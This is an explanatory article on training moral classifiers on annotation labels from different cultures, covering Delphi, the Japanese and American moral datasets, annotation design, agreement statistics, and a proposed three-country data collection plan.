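# Training models on moral labels from different cultures and measuring how their judgements differ

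## What it means to train a model on a culture's moral labels

A moral classifier is a program that takes a short description of an act and returns a verdict, such as "wrong" or "not wrong". It learns from moral labels, which are the verdicts that people, called annotators, have given on many such descriptions. If most annotators come from one country, the program learns that country's commonsense morality, the standards that most people there accept intuitively. Researchers have therefore begun to collect labels from several cultural groups, train models on them and measure how much the models' judgements differ.

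The field's stock example comes from *JCommonsenseMorality* (Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki, 2023), which reports that Delphi, a moral classifier from the Allen Institute for AI, returned "It's normal" for the input "greeting by kissing on the cheek in Japan" on 1 January 2022. The paper describes this greeting as typically inappropriate in Japan. *Does Cross-Cultural Alignment Change the Commonsense Morality of Language Models?* (Jinnai, 2024) repeats the example and calls the greeting "impolite".

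Delphi's knowledge of other countries' norms was patchy, which is harder to detect than complete ignorance. It rated the same greeting "normal" in France and "rude" in Vietnam, but it also rated eating with the left hand "normal" in India, where people consider it unclean. The obvious explanation is its training data. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) say in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* that the 1.7 million judgements Delphi learned from came mainly from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States.

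The example is also weaker evidence than its popularity suggests, because it rests on one query and the Japanese verdict comes from three researchers, not a survey. A rude act isn't necessarily immoral, so *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models*, a review of 45 datasets by Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues, separates etiquette from morality. Jiang and colleagues deliberately did not separate them, citing research in moral psychology that finds no coherent line between moral and conventional norms. Testing whether the anecdote reflects a general pattern would require many acts, many annotators from each group, and a way to score the model against each group's answers.

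### How a classifier learns from labels

The training data is a list of pairs, each consisting of a text, called an item, and a label. In the dataset of Takeshita and colleagues, the label 1 means wrong and 0 means not wrong. For example, "throwing a stone into a shrine's offering box" has the label 1, and "throwing an offering into the offering box" has the label 0. Buying up limited-edition goods to resell them is also labelled 1, while buying only enough for oneself is labelled 0.

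Developers usually take a language model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it further on the pairs, which is called fine-tuning. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) describes a typical set-up in which BERT, a language model from Google, turns each text into a list of 768 numbers. Another layer turns those numbers into a score for each possible label, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

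Before training, the probabilities are close to guesses. Training improves them by means of a loss, a number that grows when the model gives a low probability to the label that the annotator chose:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(yₙ | xₙ)

Here xₙ is the nth item, yₙ is its label, and N is the number of pairs. With natural logarithms, an item adds 0.11 to the total if the model gives the annotator's verdict a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the model gives it a probability of 0.1. The algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to lower this total.

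Nothing in the formula refers to right and wrong, and y is whatever the annotator answered. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) presumes the same objective for Delphi, whose training details were not yet public. It concludes that if training goes well, we can expect only that the model's answers will be spread roughly as they would be in a poll of the population that supplied the labels.

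A model can also lower its loss by memorising, so researchers keep some labels back. Takeshita and colleagues trained on 13,975 sentences, used 1,996 to choose settings, and tested on another 3,992. Their best model's accuracy, the share of test sentences on which it gave the annotators' verdict, was 85.6%. The annotators had called 1,868 of the test sentences wrong, so a program that always answered "not wrong" would have scored 53%.

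Accuracy misleads when one label is much more common than the other. In the collection of tweets that Ren and colleagues used, only 9.3% of annotations marked a concern with purity. A program that never found one would be 90.7% accurate and useless. F1 guards against this by combining two shares:

- Precision is the share of the items flagged by the model that annotators also called wrong.
- Recall is the share of the items called wrong by annotators that the model flagged.

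F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). The program that never flags anything has a recall of zero, and its F1 is zero too. The Japanese model had a precision of 0.845, a recall of 0.848 and an F1 of 0.846, so its accuracy did not come from simply predicting the more common label.

Most teams merge several annotators' verdicts into one label, often by majority vote, and neither score can correct for the disagreement this hides. Ren and colleagues warn that a model trained on merged labels can look highly accurate even when the annotators disagree.

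Four items are enough to show how the labels, and nothing else, can change what a model learns. Take a very crude learner that checks a sentence for two words, "kiss" and "late". It has two rules to choose from, "wrong if the sentence contains *kiss*" and "wrong if the sentence contains *late*", and it keeps whichever makes fewer errors on the training labels. Two invented groups label the same sentences:

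| Item | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting the host with a kiss | not wrong | wrong |
| Greeting the host with a bow | not wrong | not wrong |
| Arriving late and greeting the host with a kiss | wrong | wrong |
| Arriving late and greeting the host with a bow | wrong | not wrong |

On group A's labels, the "late" rule makes no errors and the "kiss" rule makes two. On group B's labels, the counts are reversed. Given the new sentence "Greeting a teacher with a kiss", group A's trained model answers "not wrong" and group B's answers "wrong". The code is identical, and nobody wrote a rule about kissing into either model. A real model has millions or billions of weights instead of two rules, but training still fits it to whatever pattern matches the labels.

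### From written rules to learned judgements

The idea of machines that follow moral standards is older than the practice of learning those standards from labels. The term "machine ethics" dates from 1987, and much of the early thinking assumed that people would write the principles down. As Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) point out in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, a rule against killing needs exceptions for self-defence and for the spider in the house, and the list of exceptions never ends. Rules can also conflict with each other, as "it is wrong to lie" does with "it is wrong to hurt your loved ones" when a lie would protect a loved one's feelings. Jiang and colleagues trace the alternative, learning from people's judgements, to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to present many cases to many people and look for patterns in their judgements. Crowdsourcing and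 neural networks made that feasible on a large scale.

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, released ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples that became a model for later ones. Their annotators were English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and they named other languages and countries as a task for the future. Delphi followed in October 2021 and drew part of its training data from ETHICS. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, count more than four million queries to its public demo. (Another line of work learns from choices instead of verdicts; its best-known source is the Moral Machine, an online game about self-driving cars in unavoidable crashes.)

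Many more datasets have appeared since, but Clausen and colleagues trace the vast majority back to ETHICS and two others, Scruples and Social-Chem-101. All three relied mainly on Reddit and crowdworkers. A team that wants a different population's judgements generally has to collect them itself. Takeshita and colleagues did so in Japan, following the ETHICS procedure closely, and gathered 19,963 sentences. *JETHICS*, published by Takeshita and Rzepka in 2026, extends the collection to about 78,000 examples.

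By then a general-purpose language model could do much of this task without fine-tuning. Takeshita and Rzepka showed OpenAI's GPT-4o eight worked examples, and it matched 94.3% of their commonsense labels. This score treats all errors alike, although their causes differ. GPT-4o accepted singing the theme song of *Anpanman*, a children's cartoon, at the end of a tearful graduation ceremony, which Japanese annotators called unacceptable. That looks like a gap in cultural knowledge. But GPT-4o also condemned "shopping without leaving any child in the car in midsummer" because it misread the negative, an error unrelated to Japan.

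### Three questions with separate answers

Two cultures can disagree without the models trained on their labels disagreeing, and the models can disagree without being unfair to either culture, so each of these three things has its own measurement.

- **Do the labels differ?** Compare the groups' verdicts on the same items. This needs no model at all.
- **Do the trained models differ?** Give the models identical inputs and count how often their verdicts part. That share is the output divergence.
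- **Is one group served worse?** Score the model that each group gets against that group's own labels. The difference in accuracy or F1 is the performance gap.

In the toy example, the groups' labels differ on two of the four sentences, and so do their models' outputs. But each model matches its own group's labels on all four, so the performance gap is zero.

Suppose instead that a company ships group A's model to everyone, so everyone gets the same answers. The model is still right about all four sentences by group A's labels, but only two by group B's. The output divergence is zero and the performance gap is 50 percentage points.

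The models can also differ even when the groups agree. Suppose a group C shares all of group A's opinions but has labelled only the second and third sentences. Greeting the host with a bow contains neither "late" nor "kiss" and is labelled not wrong. Arriving late and greeting the host with a kiss contains both and is labelled wrong. A rule based on either word fits these labels perfectly, so the learner has to pick one at random. If it picks "kiss", group C's model disagrees with group A's on half the sentences and is wrong just as often by group C's own standards. An analyst who saw only the two models might well report a cultural difference, although the disagreement came entirely from which items each group happened to label.

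In practice, a single model can fit some groups' moral judgements better than others'. *NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) asked 612 volunteers to judge 300 everyday situations and correlated Delphi's output with each group's average verdict, on a scale where 1 means the two move together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.64 for native English speakers and 0.54 for everyone else. When volunteers were grouped by the region where they had lived longest, the correlation was 0.61 for English-speaking countries and 0.49 for the countries the study calls African Islamic.

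It is less clear how much of that gap is due to culture. Delphi's correlation was highest with the Baltic countries, at 0.72, which is evidence against a simple explanation that American labels favour Americans. However, that figure rests on 140 annotations, compared with 8,289 from English-speaking countries. The African Islamic figure comes from 316 annotations and did not reach statistical significance. Those annotators also agreed with one another far less, scoring 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is consensus, compared with 0.51 in English-speaking countries. No model can closely track a group average that is mostly noise. Delphi may serve these people worse, or the study may have measured their views less well, and the correlation alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

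A difference in labels between groups may also be of little use to a model. Annotators' judgements of toxic language vary with their demographics, and Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, added layers to their models for each demographic group to make use of this variation. The layers did not significantly improve predictions of individual annotators' answers. The study tested toxicity labels rather than moral ones, and a model that fails to predict individuals might still predict group averages correctly. Even so, the result gives reason not to assume that a real difference between groups will help a model predict any one member's judgements.

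The model that best predicts a group's moral labels is not always the one trained on that group's labels. When Jinnai fine-tuned Swallow, a Japanese language model, on Japanese labels, it matched 78.8% of the ETHICS test labels, compared with 66.1% when it was fine-tuned on ETHICS labels.

### Predicting a verdict and issuing one

A model trained on a group's moral labels can support the claim that most annotators from that group would call an act wrong, and new labels from the group can confirm or refute that claim. But no number of labels can settle whether the act is wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues cite David Hume's version of this point, the distinction between what is and what ought to be.

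The vocabulary of machine learning blurs the difference between matching people's moral judgements and being morally right. When Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi was 92.8% accurate, they mean that it agreed with crowdworkers on that share of unseen items. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models, and found that the papers focused mainly on agreement with human judgements.

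In their papers, dataset builders tend not to claim that their labels are morally correct. Jiang and colleagues released their labels without endorsing them. Takeshita and Rzepka note that even if a whole society's agreement could make an act right, their labels would not show that it was, because only three or four people checked each example. Fraser and colleagues show that describing the values reflected in a model's answers is worthwhile by itself. They gave Delphi standard morality questionnaires and found that its answers ranked personal autonomy above community and divinity, roughly as young Americans do. They did not address whether that ranking is the better one.

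The model's output omits all these caveats. The output is "It's normal", without "according to crowdworkers in the United States". Talat and colleagues argue that a system that gives such verdicts is prescribing, whatever its makers intended. Naming the group in the answer would be easy and would remove some of the confusion.

Calling such a model morally mistaken, rather than inaccurate, requires a standard from outside the labels. Jiang and colleagues used the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They combined 38 rights with 213 kinds of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted every contradiction as an error. Delphi's answers contradicted 1.3% of the statements. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the figure fell to 0.2%. Some of the apparent prejudice may therefore have been description,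 since only the first wording can be read as a claim about how the world treats poor people.

Labels are still relevant to what is right. Takeshita and colleagues point out that moral philosophers routinely count it against a theory when its conclusions conflict with common intuitions, and that they usually use reflective equilibrium, revising theory and intuition in light of each other. On that view, a record of what people find wrong is evidence of what is wrong, though open to correction. But a developer cannot use that record to decide whose intuitions to start from when annotators in two countries disagree.

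## Choosing the cultural groups and collecting their labels

Most datasets of human judgements don't record where the annotators came from, so they can't show whether annotators in two countries disagree. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, measured this gap for safety datasets, in which people rate whether text or images are harmful. They found 1,062 candidate records by following citations from prominent datasets and searching the papers of major AI conferences. Only eight datasets included both demographic information about the annotators, such as age and gender, and geographic information, such as country of birth. None of the eight had annotators who were balanced by culture as well as by age, gender and ethnicity.

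The search covered safety, but a team collecting moral labels faces the same choices: who counts as a member of each group, who labels which items, what to ask and what to keep. A mistake in any of these can produce a difference between groups that has nothing to do with culture, and later analysis can't reliably remove it.

### What stands for culture

A team can't recruit a culture. It recruits people with some recorded attribute and uses that attribute as a proxy.

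Country of residence is the easiest proxy for culture to collect, but a recent immigrant may have grown up with different norms. Nationality can also mislead, because people with several nationalities may report whichever one gets them the best-paid work on a crowdsourcing platform. For these reasons, Saakyan and colleagues prefer the country where someone was born or has lived longest.

The two largest efforts described below defined cultural groups differently. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) recruited people by region of residence. This is a problem in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, two of its three Arab countries, because most people living there are foreigners. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) required people to be nationals and current residents of the country and to have spent most of their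 lives there. The stricter rule makes each group less mixed but excludes migrants, who are also part of the country.

Language is a reasonable proxy for culture if the finished model will serve everyone who speaks that language. *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (Kumar and Jurgens, 2025) grouped annotators by language, using Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. But one language group can include people from different cultures, such as Mexicans and Spaniards, and a difference between two groups may come from the wording of the items rather than from culture.

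Grouping people by self-described ethnicity can reveal differences that a national average hides. Lee and colleagues mention Singapore, whose Chinese, Malay and Indian populations they did not compare. But ethnic categories rarely carry over from one country to another. Even within the eight safety datasets, some teams recorded "Asian" while others separated South Asians from East Asians. Davani and colleagues left out caste because they wanted categories that people recognise everywhere. Ethnicity is worth recording, but it is a poor main grouping for an international comparison.

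Researchers can also measure people's values directly. Davani and colleagues gave every annotator a questionnaire of 36 statements about six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality, authority, loyalty and purity. They then grouped the annotators into six clusters by their answers, and no cluster matched a region. So country is only a rough guide to what an individual values. But such clusters would be a strange basis for measuring moral disagreement, since the researchers would have already used moral disagreement to form them.

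### The Inglehart-Welzel map

A team that uses countries as its cultural groups still has to choose which ones to include. The choice usually depends on where it can recruit annotators, and Davani and colleagues acknowledge that their recruitment panel shaped their list. The Inglehart-Welzel map offers a more principled way to choose.

The map comes from the World Values Survey, which has repeatedly asked people in many countries about their values. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found that two dimensions explain over 70% of the variance between countries in the answers. One runs from traditional to secular values. Countries near the traditional end give more weight to religion, national pride and obedience to authority. The other runs from survival to self-expression. People at the survival end put economic and physical security first and are wary of strangers,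 while people at the self-expression end care more about tolerance, personal choice and political participation. A country's average scores determine its position on the map, and the map's makers group countries into zones that also reflect religion and history. The "Latin America" zone includes the Philippines.

A team can use the map to avoid choosing three countries that are all in one corner. Saakyan and colleagues plotted the raters of the eight safety datasets on the map and found that few came from countries that combine traditional with self-expression values, or secular with survival values.

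The map is less suitable for defining the groups themselves. Saakyan and colleagues divided it into four quadrants so that each group would have enough raters, and they acknowledge that this puts Confucian and Orthodox European countries together. They also note that the survey misses some countries and has old data for others, and that critics say the map stigmatises developing countries. Choosing groups from the map can also be circular, because two of the survey questions behind its axes are about whether abortion and homosexuality are ever justifiable. If a team picks countries because they are far apart on the map and then finds that their annotators disagree about abortion, that disagreement is partly a result of how the team chose the countries.

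### Who labels which items

The groups can all label the same items (a crossed design) or each label a different set (a nested design). Nested data are easier to get because a team can combine existing datasets from different countries, but they mix differences between the groups with differences between the items.

Let R(g, S) be the share of the items in set S that group g calls wrong. If group A has labelled set S₁ and group B has labelled set S₂, the gap between them is:

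R(A, S₁) − R(B, S₂) = [R(A, S₁) − R(B, S₁)] + [R(B, S₁) − R(B, S₂)]

The first bracket compares two groups on the same items, so it measures the difference between the groups, while the second compares one group's labels on two sets of items, so it measures the difference between the sets. Suppose A calls 50% of its items wrong and B calls 40% of its own wrong. If B would have called 48% of A's items wrong, only two of the ten points come from the difference between the groups. In a nested design, B never labels A's items, so the 48% is unknown and the two brackets can't be separated. In a crossed design, both groups label the same items, so the first bracket can be measured directly.

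D3CODE (Davani et al.) and CREHate (Lee et al.) both use crossed designs. Comparing the Japanese dataset JCommonsenseMorality with ETHICS creates a nested design.

| | D3CODE | CREHate | JCommonsenseMorality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 21 countries in eight regions | Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa, United States | Japan |
| Items | 4,554 English comments | 1,580 English posts | 19,963 Japanese sentences |
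| Question | How offensive is it, on a five-point scale? | Is it hate speech? | Is it wrong or acceptable? |
| People who labelled | 4,309 | 1,061 | 15 |
| Labels per item | At least three from each region | Five from each country | Three |

Following ETHICS, Takeshita and colleagues had 50 crowdworkers each write 200 pairs of sentences, with one sentence in each pair clearly wrong and the other clearly acceptable. They split the 20,000 sentences into five batches and had three other people label each batch. The labels therefore came from fifteen people, which is very few to represent Japan, and collecting more labels from the same fifteen would not make them more representative.

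Copying the procedure didn't produce comparable items. The Japanese crowdworkers wrote new sentences on topics such as offering boxes and public baths. They also left out the grammatical subject, because the "I" that ETHICS requires sounds unnatural in Japanese. About half of the commonsense part of ETHICS consists of long Reddit posts, which have no counterpart in the Japanese data. If models score differently on the two datasets, any of these differences could be the reason.

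Hendrycks and colleagues made a small cross-cultural comparison by having ten English-speaking annotators in India relabel each short item in their commonsense test set. The Indian majority matched the original label 93.9% of the time, and the team suspected that idioms and misunderstandings explained many of the mismatches. The figure probably overstates how far the two populations agree, because the team had already removed items on which its first annotators disagreed. That step would have excluded, for example, an act that divides Americans but that nearly all Indians condemn.

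Even a crossed dataset supports only the comparisons its makers planned. For D3CODE, Davani and colleagues gave each person 40 comments and made sure that each region labelled every comment. A country with 100 participants therefore supplied at most 4,000 labels, too few to cover all 4,554 comments. The dataset is crossed by region but not by country, so a comparison of Ghana with Nigeria, for example, would rest on partly different comments.

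The choice of items also affects how much disagreement a team finds. Half of the D3CODE comments were selected because earlier raters had been likely to disagree about them, so a team can't use the dataset to estimate how often cultures disagree about ordinary text. Lee and colleagues took 980 posts from an existing, mostly American collection and gathered another 600 from Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa, using search terms that local people had suggested. On average, pairs of countries agreed on 80.5% of the mostly American posts and 76.2% of the added ones. A team that takes all its items from one country may miss some of the disagreement between the groups.

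### Verdicts, survey averages and profiles

D3CODE and CREHate contain judgements about offensive language, and few of their items involve moral questions in the philosophical sense. Strictly moral labels come in three main formats.

In ETHICS and JCommonsenseMorality, each label is a verdict on a scenario. Annotators can give verdicts quickly and a classifier can learn from them directly, but short scenarios leave things out. Ito, Ohashi and Iyatomi (2026), in *日本語常識道徳データセットにおける情報欠損検出・文脈補完の自動化検証*, had three people check 1,000 sentences from the Japanese dataset for missing context. For 58 of them, at least two of the three thought the sentence lacked the information needed to settle the label. One of these sentences, which the dataset marks as acceptable, describes attending a gym class in high heels. Annotators have to imagine the missing details, and people in different countries may well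 imagine different ones. Their labels would then differ even if their standards were the same.

Takeshita and Rzepka collected judgements slightly differently for the new parts of JETHICS, their larger Japanese dataset. Crowdworkers wrote each example and its label, and three or four others voted on whether the label fitted. Approving someone else's answer is easier than producing one, and seeing that answer may draw people towards it. Agreement among the checkers still varied widely. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.78 for the duties that go with a role, such as exam invigilator, but only 0.18 for which of two situations makes a person happier.

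The second option is to use survey averages as labels. The World Values Survey asks national samples of adults to rate 19 actions and practices, including divorce, bribery, euthanasia and dodging a fare, from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). These samples represent a country far better than crowdworkers do. But 19 averages per country are too few to train a classifier, and items like "divorce" name topics rather than describe acts in a setting. Averages also hide disagreement within a country. A country where everyone answers 5 has the same average as one where half the people answer 1 and half answer 9.

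Kumar and Jurgens used a third format for their dataset, UniMoral, collecting judgements together with profiles of the people who made them. They started from 16 dilemmas in established psychological tests, had a language model write 144 variations, and added 200 dilemmas based on Reddit posts. Three annotators per language picked one of two actions for each dilemma. In part of the study, they also explained their choice and rated how much emotions, laws, relationships and other factors had influenced it. All the annotators filled in a moral questionnaire and a cultural one.

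The profiles let a researcher check whether a difference between Hindi and Russian speakers remains among people with similar values. They also slow the work, since an annotator who answered every question got through seven dilemmas, compared with thirty for those who only chose an action. The result is 1,464 annotations per language, which should give 8,784 across six languages, but the paper's stated total is 5,256. Asking people which action they would take is also different from asking whether an action is wrong, because people can choose an act they consider wrong.

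Some labels come from a language model instead of people. Ohashi, Nakagawa and Iyatomi (2024), in *Extended Japanese Commonsense Morality Dataset with Masked Token and Label Enhancement*, more than doubled the Japanese training set, to 31,184 sentences. They removed the part in which the two sentences of a pair differ, had GPT-3.5 Turbo fill the gap in six new ways, and had the same model label the results. For example, "I gave an alcoholic drink to a 19-year-old" led to "I gave a cigarette to a 19-year-old", labelled unacceptable. A classifier trained on the larger set, eJCM, did somewhat better on the human-labelled test sentences. But 55% of the set's labels are predictions of Japanese opinion by an American company's model, so training on them to find out how Japanese judgements differ from American ones contaminates the comparison.

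Saakyan and colleagues tested whether models can stand in for raters from different cultures. They fine-tuned two models and prompted two more to predict the safety verdicts of raters in each quadrant of the map. On D3CODE, none of the four consistently beat a program that always answers "unsafe". All four were small, so stronger models may do better, but a team would need human labels to check.

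### Shared rulebooks and personal views

Annotation guidelines can be prescriptive, where annotators apply a given standard, or descriptive, where they report their own. Prescriptive guidelines make sense for a company that wants its moderators to enforce one policy, but they are usually a mistake when the goal is to compare cultures.

If annotators are told to count an act as wrong only when it harms someone who hasn't consented, those who find it shameful to tell jokes at a funeral will still label it "not wrong" because it has no victim. Every group will then agree because they all followed the same rule, and the data won't show their actual views.

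Lee and colleagues had their annotators first read the United Nations definition of hate speech, along with examples on which all five countries had agreed in a pilot. The countries still all agreed on only 56.2% of the posts. A definition evidently leaves room for interpretation, but we don't know how much more the countries would have differed without one. For D3CODE, Davani and colleagues gave half of their participants a definition of extremely offensive language and let the other half rely on their own, so the effect of the definition can be estimated in each region.

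Guidelines can also affect which items a dataset includes. Those for both ETHICS and JCommonsenseMorality told writers to avoid divisive subjects. Hendrycks and colleagues name mercy killing and capital punishment, and Takeshita and colleagues name abortion, the death penalty and euthanasia. All of these are among the 19 topics of the World Values Survey, whose designers included them because opinions vary. Both teams also filtered items by agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues kept a Reddit post only if at least 95% of voters agreed about it, and Takeshita and colleagues kept only unanimous sentences in their test set. These decisions make sense for a benchmark that needs clear answers, but together they remove much of what someone comparing cultures would want to see.

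Quality checks need the same scrutiny. Davani and colleagues excluded anyone who rated as offensive any of five comments that the researchers themselves had judged harmless. Those comments were bland enough ("Ditto to everything said here") for this to do little damage. A check based on a moral verdict is riskier, because it can remove careful people who disagree with the researchers. It's safer to test whether people understood a sentence.

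The wording of the question also affects what the labels measure. For one part of ETHICS, annotators ranked situations by how pleasant they would be for a typical person in the United States. An annotator in Lagos who was asked that question would be predicting Americans' reactions. Takeshita and colleagues told their writers to imagine whether their families would agree, which asks for something closer to a community's view than a private one. Either kind of view can be sensible to collect, as long as every group gets the same question.

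### Language and recruitment

A team that works in several countries must either translate its items or recruit only people who share a language. Davani and colleagues accepted only people who reported reading and writing English well. Everyone therefore read the same wording, but fluent English speakers in Brazil or China aren't typical of their countries, and their opinions may be closer to Americans' than their neighbours' are. If so, the design understates the differences between cultures.

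Participants who read the same wording may not understand it equally well either. They could answer that they didn't understand a comment, and those in North America, Oceania and Western Europe did so about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and in the group of China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam. The comments were in English, so Americans and Australians are unlikely to have understood them least. They may have been more willing to admit confusion, in which case some of the labels from elsewhere are guesses.

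Translating the items lets a team reach a wider population but can introduce errors. Kumar and Jurgens translated their dilemmas by machine and checked the results by hand. For the Hindi versions of their questionnaires, they used back-translation, in which one person translates the text and another translates it back to reveal shifts in meaning. Back-translation catches wrong words more easily than wrong connotations. To measure the remaining errors, a team can have bilingual people from one country label some items in both languages. Their culture stays the same, so any consistent difference must come from the language.

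Differences between recruitment platforms can also look like cultural differences. Lee and colleagues chose platforms according to where annotators were available, using Prolific for Australia, Britain and South Africa, Amazon Mechanical Turk for the United States, and Tictag for Singapore. They list this as a possible source of bias. Singapore's labels agreed least with those of the other countries. The difference may be cultural, which would fit Singapore's distance from the other countries on an index of cultural norms, but it could also come from Tictag, which was used only for Singapore. The American and British labels matched closely despite coming from different platforms, which is some reassurance, but that comparison gives no information about Tictag's users.

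Regional samples can also differ in age. Davani and colleagues aimed for at least 15% of participants aged 50 or over in each region. They reached 26% in Oceania but only 10% in sub-Saharan Africa, where 60% were 30 or younger. If older people take offence more or less easily than younger people, part of any difference between these two regions is due to age.

### Keeping every label

Researchers can study most of these problems afterwards if they keep each annotator's labels, but not if they keep only the majority vote. Suppose 55% of people in one country and 45% in another consider an act wrong. With enough annotators, the two majority labels will be opposite, although opinion differs by only 10 points. If the figures are 55% and 95%, the labels will be the same, although opinion differs by 40 points.

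Hendrycks and colleagues state that they did not save the raw data for ETHICS, so nobody can now check which items its annotators disagreed on or recover the items the team discarded. Most of the eight datasets that Saakyan and colleagues found include an identifier for each item and each rater, which helps later researchers tell whether harsh judgements come from one rater or from a country's raters more generally. These records also create a privacy risk, because a rater's age, ethnicity, birthplace and moral opinions may together be enough to identify them. Grouping ages into broad bands and removing free-text answers reduces this risk with little loss of useful data.

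### A specification for three countries

The United States, Nigeria and Japan would make a good first set. They are far apart on the Inglehart-Welzel map, and Davani and colleagues managed to recruit in all three. Americans and Nigerians can also read the same English text, so comparing their labels needs no translation.

1. Have people in each country write 1,200 short scenarios from the same instructions, with divisive subjects allowed. Ask a few readers in all three countries to flag missing context, and repair those scenarios before labelling starts.
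2. Collect labels for all 3,600 scenarios in every country. Reserve 600 for testing, 200 from each country.
3. Recruit people who were born in the country and have lived there longest, with the same quotas for age and gender everywhere. Record nationality, languages, religion and self-described ethnicity, but don't group by them in the main analysis.
4. Ask "Is this wrong, in your own view?" and offer "wrong", "not wrong", "it depends on something the text doesn't say" and "I don't understand". Give no definition of wrong. Screen people with comprehension questions only.
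5. Get five labels per country for each training scenario and 25 for each test scenario. With 25, the standard error of the share of a country that calls an act wrong is at most ten percentage points.
6. Translate between English and Japanese with back-translation, and have bilingual Japanese annotators label 200 scenarios in both languages.
7. Use one recruitment platform throughout. If that proves impossible, recruit a second American sample on the other platform, to see how much the platform alone changes.
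8. Give everyone a short moral questionnaire after the labelling, so that it can't influence the verdicts.
9. Release every label with anonymous identifiers for the annotator and the scenario, and keep the scenarios on which people split.

This comes to 30,000 labels per country. If each person labels 40 scenarios, that takes 750 people per country, or 2,250 across the three countries, plus the bilingual group. Davani and colleagues recruited almost twice as many.

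## Testing whether the labels differ by culture

Two groups from the same town will disagree about some items, so a test for cultural differences has to check whether groups from different countries disagree more than two groups from the same place would. Most of the evidence below comes from judgements of offensive or unsafe language, so the methods are more likely to apply to moral labels than the numerical results are.

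In Lee and colleagues' hate speech dataset, each country's label for a post was the majority verdict of its annotators. All five countries gave the same label to only 56.2% of posts. Australia and Britain agreed on 83.7% of posts, while Singapore and South Africa, the pair that agreed least, did so on 74.0%.

To test how much of this disagreement was due to country, Lee and colleagues drew two random groups of five from the 25 labels on each post, compared the groups' majority verdicts, and repeated this 100,000 times. The random groups disagreed on 19% of posts on average, nearly as often as pairs of countries, which disagreed on 21.2%.

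Pairs of countries varied widely around that average. Australia and Britain agreed more often than random groups did, while agreement between Singapore and South Africa was more than eight standard deviations below the random average. Agreement also tended to be lower between countries whose norms differed more, with a correlation of −0.66 between agreement and an index of cultural distance. But there are only ten pairs, and four of them include Singapore, so one unusual sample could account for much of the pattern.

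Samples can be unusual in ways that have little to do with culture. In the same dataset, labels also differed significantly by race, gender and education. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues) points to a similar problem in D3CODE, the 21-country dataset of offensiveness ratings. Chinese raters gave the lowest ratings of any country, but two-thirds of them were aged 30 to 50, a far larger share than in any other country's sample. Women made up 30% of the Japanese raters and 62% of the Canadian ones.

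Some disagreements are about what a post means, so people who label it differently may still share the same values. Two members of Lee's team examined 400 posts on which the countries had split and attributed 44% of the disagreements to ambiguity, with sarcasm the most common single cause.

### Agreement within and between groups

Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic that allows for chance. One of the most flexible is Krippendorff's alpha, which works with any number of raters and possible answers:

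α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

The observed disagreement is how often two raters give the same item different labels. The expected disagreement is how often they would if each rater's labels were shuffled at random among the items. Suppose every rater labels 10% of items "wrong". Two people labelling at random at that rate would differ on 18% of items. If real raters also differ on 18%, their alpha is 0, even though they agree on 82%. If they differ on 9%, their alpha is 0.5.

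In the hate speech dataset, agreement among annotators from the same country (alpha) ranged from 0.34 in Singapore to 0.46 in the United States across the five countries. Low agreement within a country also limits how well any model can predict that country's labels.

*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) compares groups by calculating alpha within a group and then a version of alpha that pairs one rater from inside the group with one from outside. The first divided by the second is the group association index. A value of 1 means members agree with outsiders as much as with each other. A value above 1 suggests a shared perspective, and a value below 1 suggests that the group is a poor way to divide people.

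Davani and colleagues calculated the index for the eight regions in D3CODE. It was highest for sub-Saharan Africa, at 1.36, followed by North America, at 1.31. But the levels of agreement behind these ratios were low. Sub-Saharan African raters had an alpha of 0.14 among themselves and 0.10 with everyone else.

The index also misses some differences in how lenient groups are. Raters from China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam gave some of the lowest ratings on average, yet their index was exactly 1.00. They were more lenient than most people but didn't agree with each other about which comments were bad. A model trained on their labels could learn to flag fewer comments, but the labels would contain little shared pattern for deciding which ones.

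### Shuffling the raters

An index of 1.15 could be due to chance. The usual significance tests are unsuitable because they assume that every label is independent, and labels from the same person or on the same item are not. Prabhakaran and colleagues use a permutation test instead. They shuffle the raters' profiles many times, so that a Ghanaian's labels might count as a Canadian's, and recalculate the index after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a more extreme index than the real one, so it is 0.03 if 3% of them do.

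The test randomly reassigns people to groups, keeping each person's labels together. Lee and colleagues instead formed random groups by mixing the labels post by post. If a country's sample happens to include a few very strict people, this method splits their labels between both groups, which makes chance variation look smaller than it is. The gap between Singapore and South Africa is probably too large for this to explain, but "eight standard deviations" is not a reliable measure of how far it exceeds chance.

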